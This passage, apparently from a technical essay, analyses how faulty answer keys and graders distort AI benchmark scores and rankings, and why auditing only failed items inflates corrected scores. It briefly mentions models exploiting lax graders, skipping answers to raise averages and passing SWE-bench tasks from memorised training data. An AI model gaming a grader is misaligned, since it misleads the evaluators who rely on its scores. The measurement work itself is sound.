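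The token limit did not explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that this was well within the limit and suggested that models cut their answers short to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, so the models were making mistakes long before length mattered. When Apple switched off the randomness in the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the collapse came one disk earlier, so randomness did not explain it either.

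Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, though they ran only ten trials per size. Lawsen found that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, but ran too few trials for a firm result. The programs show that the models know the standard method, but carrying it out move by move is a different task.

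Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated River Crossing using only solvable settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Apple had not tested this model, so its success doesn't show that the original test had hidden an ability. A boat for four also makes the puzzle much easier, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which keeps every actor with their own agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings and no searching. The new test was fairer but also easier, and the model may have been better too.

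*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls it a classic blunder to overlook mundane explanations of a model's results in favour of the hypothesis being tested. In River Crossing, a short program could have checked the most mundane explanation, that the puzzle had no solution. Six pairs and a boat have at most 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements, which a computer can search almost instantly.

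### Why one bug matters more in a generated suite

In a suite of 690 hand-written items, seven faulty ones would lower the maximum possible score by 1.0 percentage point. If the items were instead generated from 69 templates, with ten items each, as in WorkBench, seven faulty templates could lower it by 10.1 points.

Even without faults, the suite is less precise than its 690 items suggest. Items from one template resemble each other, so a model that passes the first nine will probably pass the tenth. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if the items are independent and 1 if all the items from a template always give the same result. With n items in total and m from each template, the effective sample size is

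n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For a model that scores 90% on the 690 items, this gives:

| Correlation within a template (ρ) | Effective number of items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 690 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 246 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 69 | 3.6 |

The value of ρ differs between suites, and an evaluator can estimate it from item-by-item results. Anyone who reports the standard error for 690 independent items assumes ρ is zero.

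Clustering also affects how to audit a suite. An auditor who picks 69 items at random will miss about 24 of the 69 templates. Picking one item from each template takes the same effort and covers them all. Even then, the auditor can miss faults that depend on the sampled values, such as the calendar error, which appears only when an interval crosses into a new year.

### How regeneration changes the difficulty

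Rerunning a repaired generator can also replace items from templates that were never broken. Suppose half the values a template can draw produce hard items, which a model passes 60% of the time, and the other half produce easy ones, which it always passes. The model's expected score on the template is 80%, but a draw of ten items might include seven hard ones, for an expected score of 72%, or only three, for 88%. Across 69 such templates these differences mostly cancel out, but the model's overall expected score would still typically change by about one point between two complete draws. Near the ceiling, that is as large as the gap between leading models.

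This kind of shift is random and can go either way. Changing the generator's settings can cause a systematic shift, as the larger boat did in River Crossing, and so can filtering out unsolvable items. A filter that discards every item a solver can't settle within a minute may remove the hardest solvable items along with the impossible ones.

*A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances* (Dang, Akgün and Nightingale, 2022) shows how strongly settings affect a generator's output. Its system, AutoIG, produces problems for constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of rules. AutoIG searches through generator settings for "graded" instances, which a given solver can finish in between 10 seconds and 20 minutes. Each search had a budget of 2,000 runs.

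For Google's solver OR-Tools, the search found only four graded instances of a carpet-cutting problem and one of a routing problem. In carpet-cutting, almost half the runs used settings that could not produce an instance, and most of the others produced instances that OR-Tools quickly proved had no solution. In the routing problem, most instances were trivially easy to solve. Dang and colleagues suggest adding rules to the carpet-cutting generator and allowing larger values in the routing one. The results also depended on the solver, as most carpet-cutting instances were too hard for Yuck, which uses a different search method.

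New instances of the same problem can also change how solvers rank. Dang and colleagues compared four solvers on their own graded instances and on those from an established competition. On one resource-scheduling problem, OR-Tools and Chuffed swapped places between the two sets. The competition had used only five to ten instances per problem, so chance may have affected its ranking.

### Checks before release

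For many puzzles, a solver can prove that an item has exactly one solution. It finds a solution, adds a rule that forbids it, and searches again. If the second search proves that no other solution exists, the first is unique. Sileo and colleagues use a related test for a task in which the model fills in a missing line of a mathematical proof. They try every candidate line and keep the item only if exactly one completes the proof. But the uniqueness check in SynLogic's Minesweeper generator doesn't establish uniqueness. It passes any board on which it finds at least one certain mine, so the answer key can omit other mines that the player could deduce.

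Some solvability checks are incomplete by design. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) have a language model write generators for planning problems, then test the generated instances automatically. They reject instances whose goal is already met at the start and use the theorem prover Z3 to check the instances against the user's constraints. They check solvability with a fast estimate that rules out some impossible instances, but note that an instance can pass this test and still have no solution.

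Fixed seeds prevent accidental changes in difficulty. A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, and the same seed with the same code produces the same items. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) store the seed and settings with every item in *MindTopo*, a benchmark of spatial puzzles. When they added a harder level, they kept items from the previous release as the easy level, so their human scores on those items remained usable. A seed alone may not reproduce the same items after a repair, because one extra random draw in the new code can change every draw after it. Storing the sampled values as well is safer, because the author can then correct an answer key without replacing the question.

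The best protection against wrong answer keys is to recompute the answers with a separate program that reads the prompt the model sees. In the calendar task, such a program would read the printed dates and produce answers that differ from the faulty key, whereas a program that read the stored dates would repeat the error.

Simpler automatic tests catch fewer faults. Every generator in Reasoning Core has a test to check that the answer key gets full credit and that unrelated answers don't all pass. This test would catch the fault in the Game of Life grader but not the one in the syllogism checker. Sileo and colleagues caution that it does not establish that the answers are right.

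A check can also be circular. One Reasoning Gym task asks for the integral of a function, and its grader differentiates the answer to see whether the original function comes back. Sometimes the software fails to solve the integral and stores the unsolved expression as the answer key. Differentiating that expression also returns the original function, so the key passes the check.

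## How far do scores move when a test is corrected?

The score identity gives a rough forecast of what a repair will do. Here f and p are again the shares of items that wrongly reject and wrongly accept answers, and g, h and a are the model's pass rates on those two groups and on the sound items:

observed score = (1 − f − p)·a + f·g + p·h

A complete repair makes every item sound. If the model passes the repaired items as often as it passes the others, its new score is a. Subtracting the old score gives

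change = f·(a − g) − p·(h − a)

The first term is the increase in the model's score from correct answers the test no longer rejects, and the second is the decrease from wrong answers it no longer accepts.

If 5% of items reject every correct answer (g = 0) and another 5% accept any answer (h = 1), the forecast depends only on how good the model is.

| Pass rate on sound items | Score before repair | Score after repair | Change (points) |
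|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.0% | 30% | −2.0 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 77.0% | 80% | +3.0 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | +4.5 |

This repair fixes equal numbers of items that reject correct answers and items that accept wrong ones, but it still raises the strongest model's score. A strong model gives mostly correct answers, so without the repair it loses more points to the first kind of item than it gains from the second. The opposite is true of a weak model. The repair also widens the gap between the best and worst models in the table from 58.5 points to 65.

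The break-even pass rate is p/(f + p), which is 50% here. If lax items made up only a tenth of the faults, it would be 10%, and nearly every model would gain. So we should expect a strong model's score to rise after a correction, even if the maintainers have no preference for higher scores.

### Why faults surface late

Faulty items are hard to notice while models are weak, because weak models fail so many sound items as well. If a share f of items always reject, and the rest are sound, their share of a model's failures is

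f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

If 5% of a test's items are broken and every model fails them, those items account for about 6% of the failures of a model that passes 20% of the sound items, 21% for a model that passes 80%, and 51% for one that passes 95%. Someone who reads 20 failed answers from the weakest model can expect to find about one broken item, and would probably dismiss it as bad luck. In 20 failed answers from the strongest model, they would find about ten.

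When CORE-Bench Hard was new, the best agents scored around 20%, failing about 36 of its 45 tasks. Its maintainers have since found grading errors or other faults in nine tasks, so faulty tasks can account for at most a quarter of those early failures. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only ten tasks in its best run, and eight of those failures disappeared once the maintainers had dealt with the faults.

### Regrading answers that a model has already given

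The clearest evidence comes from cases in which the maintainers keep a model's answers and change only the grading, because any difference in the score must then come from the test.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 42% to 95% in two steps. Replacing the maintainers' own harness, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. The tasks and grading stayed the same, so this gain did not come from correcting the test. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out grading errors to the maintainers, who regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one whose dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%. Before rounding, the new harness added 35.6 points and the corrections added 17.7. About two of the 17.7 points came from removing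 the impossible task, which reduced the total from 45 tasks to 44.

Some of the errors came from how the grader allowed for variation between runs. The team had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range based on how much the three results varied. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks had descriptions with more than one valid reading. Opus 4.5 also often used correct methods that the team had not foreseen.

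The regrading covered only one run. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists that run at 95.5% "w/ manual validation" beside its raw score of 77.78%, but gives only raw scores for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the runner-up, scored 62.2%, or 28 of 45 tasks. If the same faults lowered its score as much as possible, its corrected score would be 36 of 44, or 82%. Comparing 95.5% with 62.2% may therefore overstate the gap considerably. The team also concentrated on tasks that the agent had failed, which can by itself inflate a corrected score.

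The effect of the harness varied by model. Using Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. Nobody regraded Opus 4.5's CORE-Agent run, so it isn't clear that regrading would have added 17.7 points there.

One line of code caused a much larger change in scores. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. One was the SARA numeric task in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, which has 96 questions about how much tax someone owes. The published scorer accepts answers within roughly 10% of the correct amount, but it deletes decimal points before parsing the number. An answer of $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713, about a hundred times the correct amount, and is rejected.

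Xiao and Cai had three models answer the questions once and then scored the same answers again with the decimal point left in. The number accepted went from 8, 9 and 8 to 87, 83 and 84. They then fixed a second fault in the rule for accepting an answer x when the key is r:

|x/(r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

The 0.1 added to r prevents division by zero. But when the correct tax is zero, the scorer rejects an answer of zero, which gives |0 − 1| = 1, and accepts an answer of ten cents, which gives exactly 0. Four of the 96 answer keys are zero, and fixing the rule gave each model four more points.

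| Model | LegalBench SARA, accepted of 96 | RuleArena Tax, accepted of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 → 91 | 209 → 224 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 → 87 | 241 → 261 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 → 88 | 195 → 220 |

The rise of more than 80 percentage points on SARA was possible because the original score mostly measured whether a model wrote out the cents. An answer of $259,487, without cents, would have passed even before the correction. This kind of fault doesn't have a fixed f, since the number of items it spoils depends on how the model formats its answers.

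The last column of the table comes from RuleArena Tax, another of the nine benchmarks. On one line of a tax form, the filer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that computed the answer keys kept the negative number. In one case, this turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. The correction changed 27 of the 300 keys and raised all three scores.

This time the forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the order, because Gemma, the weakest of the three, gained most. Its answers matched at least 25 of the 27 corrected keys (93%), compared with about 71% of the other 273. The repaired items were easier for Gemma than the rest of the suite, so the assumption that a model passes both at the same rate did not hold. Haiku gained 16 points from the correction but also lost one, on an item where a second miscalculation had happened to make its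 answer match the wrong key.

### FrontierMath: when the problems change too

If the maintainers rewrite a question, the old answers no longer apply, so somebody has to run the models again. The new scores then also reflect random variation between runs and any change in settings.

The largest recent correction of this kind concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate. By 11 May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page.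 On 12 June, Epoch AI released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of problems. The changelog on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350.

The estimated share of problems with errors rose from 10% to 42% in eight months, while models went from failing most of the problems to solving most of them. This is consistent with errors becoming easier to notice as models fail fewer problems for other reasons. The models had also become good enough at mathematics to help check the problems.

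Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that rankings on version 2 of FrontierMath are similar and scores are "higher across the board". It doesn't give before-and-after scores for any model, but two other sources together supply them for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives its scores on the old version as 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. For version 2, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that collects leaderboard results, lists 82.5% and 58.5%. The version 2 scores are second-hand, so they deserve less trust than the earlier ones.

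The score identity gives values close to these figures. If every faulty problem rejected correct answers and no problem was lax, the new score should be the old one divided by 1 − f.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Faulty problems (f) | Old score | Forecast | Reported new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 128 of 300 (43%) | 50% | 87% | 82.5% |
| Tier 4 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 38% | 61% | 58.5% |

Both forecasts are slightly too high. GPT-5.4 Pro may have solved some of the faulty problems before they were repaired, or the repaired problems may be harder than average. Chance alone could explain the Tier 4 difference, since the standard error on 41 private problems is nearly eight points.

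Claude Fable 5 led version 2 at its release with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. Its score on Tiers 1–3 was 37 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's record of 50% from before the revision. On the figures above, about 32 of those points come from the revision and fewer than five from the better model. On Tier 4 the increase was 50 points, with about 21 from the revision and 29 from the better model.

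Other published pairs of old and new scores are less reliable. In *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the new score at about 75%. The changes to the test can't account for the whole rise. A score of 35.4% on the old version's 48 private problems means GPT-5.5 solved 17. Epoch AI removed seven problems and corrected at most 12 of the remaining 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved the same 17 and all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. Some of the rise must therefore come from chance, different settings or the mixing of sources.

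The finding that rankings stayed similar also has limits. Epoch AI filled in version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models", according to its posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A smaller fix to the old version was selective in a different way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that, after correcting the wording of one Tier 4 problem, Epoch AI reran it only on models that had scored over 10%, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models probably wouldn't have solved it, but under such a rule only strong models can benefit.

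### BIRD: when the leaders fall

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, an agent translates a plain-language question into SQL, the language for querying databases. The grader runs the agent's query and a reference query and checks whether they return the same result. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of a 498-example subset of BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark. In one example, the annotator had taken "grades 1 through 12" to mean K-12, which includes kindergarten.

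To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's 1,534 development items and corrected the 48 that contained errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 notes with background knowledge, sometimes more than one of these in the same example. For six examples they also changed the data in the database to catch wrong queries that could otherwise pass. One question asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and its reference query sorted lap times as text. That works for laps under ten minutes but would rank "11:00" below "2:00". Jin and Zhu corrected the query and added an invented 11-minute lap, so any agent that sorts the times as text now fails.

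They then used both versions to test all 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard that they could reproduce. Twelve scores rose and four fell, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. On average, an agent gained 16.4 examples and lost 8.0, a net gain of 8.4.

The most successful agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. It gained 26 examples and lost seven. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 750 times. SFT CodeS-15B fell the most, from 56% to 52%, with nine gains and 13 losses. A split at least that uneven would occur about half the time, so its decline could easily be noise.

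Correcting the test changed the rankings a great deal. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh and OpenSearch-SQL from second to 11th, while MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.32, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. With 16 agents, that estimate is imprecise (the approximate 95% interval is −0.2 to 0.7). The choice of 100 examples does not seem to have caused the changes, because the agents' order on the uncorrected sample agreed well with their order on the full development set (0.85).

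The fall of the two leaders does not necessarily contradict the forecast that strong models gain, because the forecast applies to models with a high pass rate on sound items. A model can also top a faulty leaderboard by giving answers that faulty items wrongly accept, in which case g in the identity is well above zero. The two leaders each lost 14 examples that they had passed before, more than any other agent.

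Jin and Zhu found that several reference queries counted the same entry more than once because the annotator had left out the keyword DISTINCT. CHESS had included it, so it lost points on the original test and gained them on the corrected one. On two of the same examples, SFT CodeS-15B had also left out DISTINCT, so it lost those points when Jin and Zhu corrected the reference queries.

Corrected reference queries explain only part of CHESS's gain. Of the 26 examples it newly passed, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference query in 12, and in 11 of those the query CHESS wrote for the old version already matched the new reference. In the other 14, they had also reworded the question or the background note. CHESS may have already interpreted those questions correctly, or it may have needed the clearer wording.

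### Repairs that lower scores

A repair lowers scores when it mostly removes false passes. The best-known example is EvalPlus, a 2023 project that extended HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. HumanEval checked each program with only a few tests, so a program could pass while failing on unusual inputs. EvalPlus generated many more tests for every problem, and models' scores fell. In the identity, extra tests reduce p and leave f unchanged, provided the new tests are correct. The score then changes by −p·(h − a), which is never positive as long as lax items are easier to pass than sound ones.

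Xiao and Cai found a different cause in ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents. The official evaluator skips any question for which the model submitted no answer, so a model can raise its average by failing to respond. All three of their models attempted 285 questions in a fixed output format. Haiku produced a usable entry for every question, but 24 entries were missing for Luna and 53 for Gemma. Counting the missing entries as zero lowered Luna's score from 52.3% to 47.9% and Gemma's from 58.0% to 47.2%, while Haiku's stayed at 58.6%. The correction widened Gemma's gap to Haiku from 0.6 points to 11.4 and put Gemma behind Luna.

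Other false passes probably exist whose effect nobody has measured. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, includes a task that requires the agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the correct totals but the wrong budget decisions, and the grader gave them full credit. Fixing that check would lower the score of any agent that gets the decision wrong, but they didn't test replies from real agents, so the size of the drop is unknown.

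### Do corrections matter if the rankings survive?

Some readers conclude from cases like FrontierMath that a faulty test is good enough for choosing a model. Digital Applied accepts that the absolute scores were wrong, but argues that a benchmark with a high error rate can still rank models if the errors affect all of them proportionally.

The identity shows that if g and h are the same for every model, the observed score is a fixed fraction of a plus a constant, so a higher a always gives a higher score and the ranking stays the same however many faults the test has. FrontierMath probably comes close to meeting this condition. Its answers are often large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model will rarely produce the same wrong answer as a faulty key. BIRD is far from meeting it, because forgetting to remove duplicates is a natural mistake for both people and agents. An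 evaluator who wants to rely on a ranking from a faulty test should therefore check whether a model could plausibly arrive at the wrong keys. If it could, the ranking partly reflects which models make the same mistakes as the annotators.

Even when the faults leave the order of the models unchanged, they make it less certain, because they multiply the gaps between scores by 1 − f − p and the noise does not shrink with them. Two models that would score 82.5% and 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 are 4.5 points apart, which is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. With 43% of the problems rejecting every answer, the same models would score about 47% and 50%, and the gap would be only 0.6 standard errors. The old version could have put them in the right order, but the scores would have been weak evidence for it.

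Absolute scores matter when someone has set a threshold in advance. The maintainers of CORE-Bench had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. Regrading raised the score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 78% to 95%, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* announces the opening of the private set based on the corrected score. Similarly, a company that required 75% accuracy would have rejected CHESS based on the old BIRD sample but accepted it based on the new one.

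Errors in a test also distort forecasts. When Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 how much of FrontierMath was within reach, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all attempts. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and judged that about 20% were likely to be out of reach for current models. The later audit found faults in 42%. If few of the faulty problems were solvable as written, models had already solved nearly every solvable problem, and many of those that seemed out of reach were broken.

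## Why does checking only the failed items inflate a corrected score?

Four of the 16 agents on BIRD scored lower after Jin and Zhu corrected the benchmark. Scores could fall because they had drawn their examples at random and checked all of them, including those that agents had passed. A team that wants to know why its model lost points will usually start with the failures, which saves a lot of reading but biases the corrected score upwards.

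Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 items. In 40 of its 100 failures, the model was right and the answer key or the grader was wrong. In 30 of its 900 passes, the model was wrong but was marked correct. Its true score is therefore 900 + 40 − 30 = 910 items, or 91.0%. An auditor who checks only the failures finds the 40 but misses the 30, and so raises the score from 90.0% to 94.0%, three points too high.

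In general, for n items with u false failures and v undeserved passes,

true score = observed score + (u − v)/n

score after a failure-only audit = observed score + u/n

The second figure is too high by v/n. Checking the failures more carefully doesn't reduce this error. The auditor in the example judged all 100 failures correctly, and the corrected score was still three points too high.

Re-examining only the failed items cannot lower a score, because each one either stays a failure or becomes a pass. Deleting the faulty items has much the same effect. Without the 40 false failures, the model has 900 passes out of 960, or 93.8%.

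Even a worthless review of only the failed items would raise the score. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin for each of the 100 failures and changes the result to a pass on heads. About 50 failures would become passes, and the score would rise to about 95%, a point higher than after the careful audit. If the auditor graded all 1,000 items by coin toss, the score would drop to about 50% and the problem would be obvious.

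Undeserved passes are easy to overlook because they are rare among the passes. In the example, they make up 3.3% of the passes, while false failures make up 40% of the failures. Someone who reads 20 passes at random has an even chance of finding nothing wrong. But there are nine times as many passes as failures, so the undeserved passes still cancel three-quarters of the apparent gain.

The bias can also distort comparisons between models. A model that has learned to exploit a lax grader keeps all the points it gained that way. If the auditor regrades only one model's failures, only that model can gain. This is one reason to be careful with Claude Opus 4.5's regraded result on CORE-Bench.

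### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical laboratories ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they began to detect infections such as chlamydia by copying a microbe's DNA until there was enough to measure. The usual reference method was culture, growing the organism from a sample. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains that a new test that is more sensitive than the reference will find many infections the reference has missed, and each one will look like a false alarm.

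Laboratories therefore retested the samples on which the new test disagreed with the reference and reclassified patients according to the result, a practice known as discrepant analysis. In an AI benchmark, the model corresponds to the new test, the answer key to the reference, and a failed item to a disagreement between the two.

*Discrepant Analysis* (McAdam, 2000) uses a coin to show what is wrong with the method. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 samples, the reference test finds 170 positives and the new test detects 155 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of infected samples it detects) is 91.2%. The new test is also positive on 40 samples the reference calls negative. McAdam tosses a coin for each of those 40 instead of retesting them, and 20 become "true" positives.

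The new test is now credited with detecting 175 of 190 positives, a sensitivity of 92.1%. Its specificity, the share of uninfected samples it correctly calls negative, rises from 95.2% (790 of 830) to 97.5% (790 of 810). Both figures have improved even though nobody has learned anything about any of the patients.

Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, agreed with McAdam and stressed that the estimates are biased upwards even when a perfect test settles every disagreement. The perfect test is never run on samples where the new test and the reference made the same mistake. In an earlier article, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu argued that the new test should play no part in deciding who is infected, but in discrepant analysis its result determines which samples are checked again.

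Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that leaving errors in the reference uncorrected also biases the estimates, perhaps by more. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which errors in the reference make a test with 98% sensitivity appear to have 67.1%. They conclude that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but that either the raised or the original figure may be closer to the truth.

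Their numerical example, which uses 3,000 invented samples, happens to favour the defenders. In it, a perfect test checks 200 samples from each of four groups.

| New test | Reference test | Samples | Share infected, by the perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% |

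If we trust the reference, the new test detects 1,800 of 2,000 infections, or 90.0%. Discrepant analysis corrects only the two middle rows, where the tests disagree, and gives 2,040 of 2,070, or 98.6%. Correcting all four rows gives 1,950 of 2,040, or 95.6%. The estimate from discrepant analysis is 3.0 percentage points too high, and the uncorrected estimate is 5.6 points too low.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998, partly to discuss how to resolve discrepant results. A later systematic review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warns that discrepant analysis may have inflated some of the published accuracy figures.

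### When is a partial correction better than none?

For a benchmark score, the defenders' argument comes down to a simple condition. The uncorrected score is wrong by the difference between u and v, and the score after a failure-only audit is wrong by v. The audit therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if

v < u/2

With 40 false failures, checking only the failed items brings the score closer to the true score only if there are fewer than 20 undeserved passes. The example has 30, so the original 90.0% is closer to the true 91.0% than the "corrected" 94.0% is. With ten undeserved passes, the true score would be 93.0% and the corrected score would be closer.

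The type of test gives some indication of which case applies. On FrontierMath, a wrong answer will rarely match the key by accident, so v is probably small and correcting the failures fixes most of the scoring errors. Wrong answers are more likely to be marked correct on a multiple-choice test or when a program is checked by only a few unit tests.

Even when v is unknown, a failure-only audit gives an upper limit on the true score, provided the auditor has found all the false failures. In the example, that limit is 94.0%. An audit that finds few faults therefore shows that most of the model's failures were real.

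### What the SWE-bench Verified audit measured

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing problems. OpenAI chose the ones its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that a reviewer had flagged. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%), even though experts had screened the whole benchmark in 2024.

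In 49 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentions, so the tests crash on many working repairs. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

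Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. It was right to examine the problems that a strong model often fails to answer this question. Most of them turned out to be faulty, so a lead of a few points on the benchmark is poor evidence of better programming.

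The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the 138 that were audited, but 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. The benchmark's error rate could be higher than 16.4%, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. o3 solved those consistently, so probably few of their tests reject nearly every correct repair, but I would expect them to include most of the tests that are too weak and let wrong repairs pass. UTBoost, a 2025 project, looked for such undeserved passes on SWE-bench.

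OpenAI did find some suspicious passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had been trained on the release notes.

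If the 82 faulty problems had rejected every repair, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Models that remember the original code can exceed that limit. An auditor who reviewed only GPT-5.2's failures would credit it for the faulty problems it failed and let it keep its points for the faulty problems it passed from memory.

### ImageNet-Hard: what the passes were worth

People have relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, so we can compare the share of wrong labels among the images that models fail with the share in the whole set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 103 image classifiers and used a recent relabelling, ReImageNet, as the truth. It counted a label as wrong if the object it named was not in the picture.

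| Images examined | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All validation images | 11.1% |
| Images that one standard classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong | 28% |
| Images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels get wrong | 61% |

An auditor who checked only the last group and reported 61% as ImageNet's label error rate would be quoting more than five times the true rate. The auditor would also miss most of the wrong labels, since only about a fifth of them are in that group. Checking every image that a typical classifier failed would find more, but still only 53% of the wrong labels, because the classifier matched the wrong label on the other 47%.

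Guo then measured how corrected labels change scores on ImageNet-Hard. This benchmark contains images selected because CLIP, an earlier model, misclassified them in all 324 zoomed views. About half of the images come from ImageNet, so Guo could regrade them using the new labels. Of the regraded images with a clear verdict, 32% showed none of the accepted answers.

Guo regraded the models in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts the new labels but also keeps the old ones, so no model can lose a pass. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, a gain of 8.0 points. Strict scoring accepts only classes that the annotators had found in the image. The same model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain of only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2. (The starting scores differ because strict scoring leaves out images that show none of the 1,000 classes.)

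Under strict scoring, the model gained 26% of its original errors and lost 13% of its original successes. The second percentage is half the first, but the model had nearly twice as many successes as errors:

- gained: 26% of 35.7 points = 9.3 points
- lost: 13% of 64.3 points = 8.4 points

The difference is 0.9 points, which matches the reported 1.0 apart from rounding. Checking only the failed images would have put the model at about 73.6%. The full correction removed about nine-tenths as many passes as it added, far more than half, so checking only the failures would have been much less accurate than making no correction.

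Strict scoring may still miss some undeserved passes because it leaves out about 700 images that, according to the annotators, contain no object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Judging by the two starting scores, the model had passed about half of those images.

The exact figures depend on ReImageNet, and it and an older relabelling disagree about whether the label is right for 14% of images. Guo also added strict scoring after the planned analysis, and has not yet released the code and data. But the gap between 8.0 points and 1.0 is large, and one would expect a gap in that direction from any test with many undeserved passes. The order of the models changed little under strict scoring, and none of the top ten moved more than two places.

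### Sampling the passes

The most direct remedy is to read a random sample of the passes as well. Suppose the auditor in the first example reads all 100 failures and 150 of the 900 passes, and finds 40 false failures and five undeserved passes. The sample covers one pass in six, so each undeserved pass found stands for six in the whole suite. The corrected number of passes is 900 + 40 − 6 × 5 = 910, which gives the true score of 91.0%.

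In general, the auditor divides each count by the share of items reviewed:

corrected score = (passes + u/r₁ − v/r₂) / n

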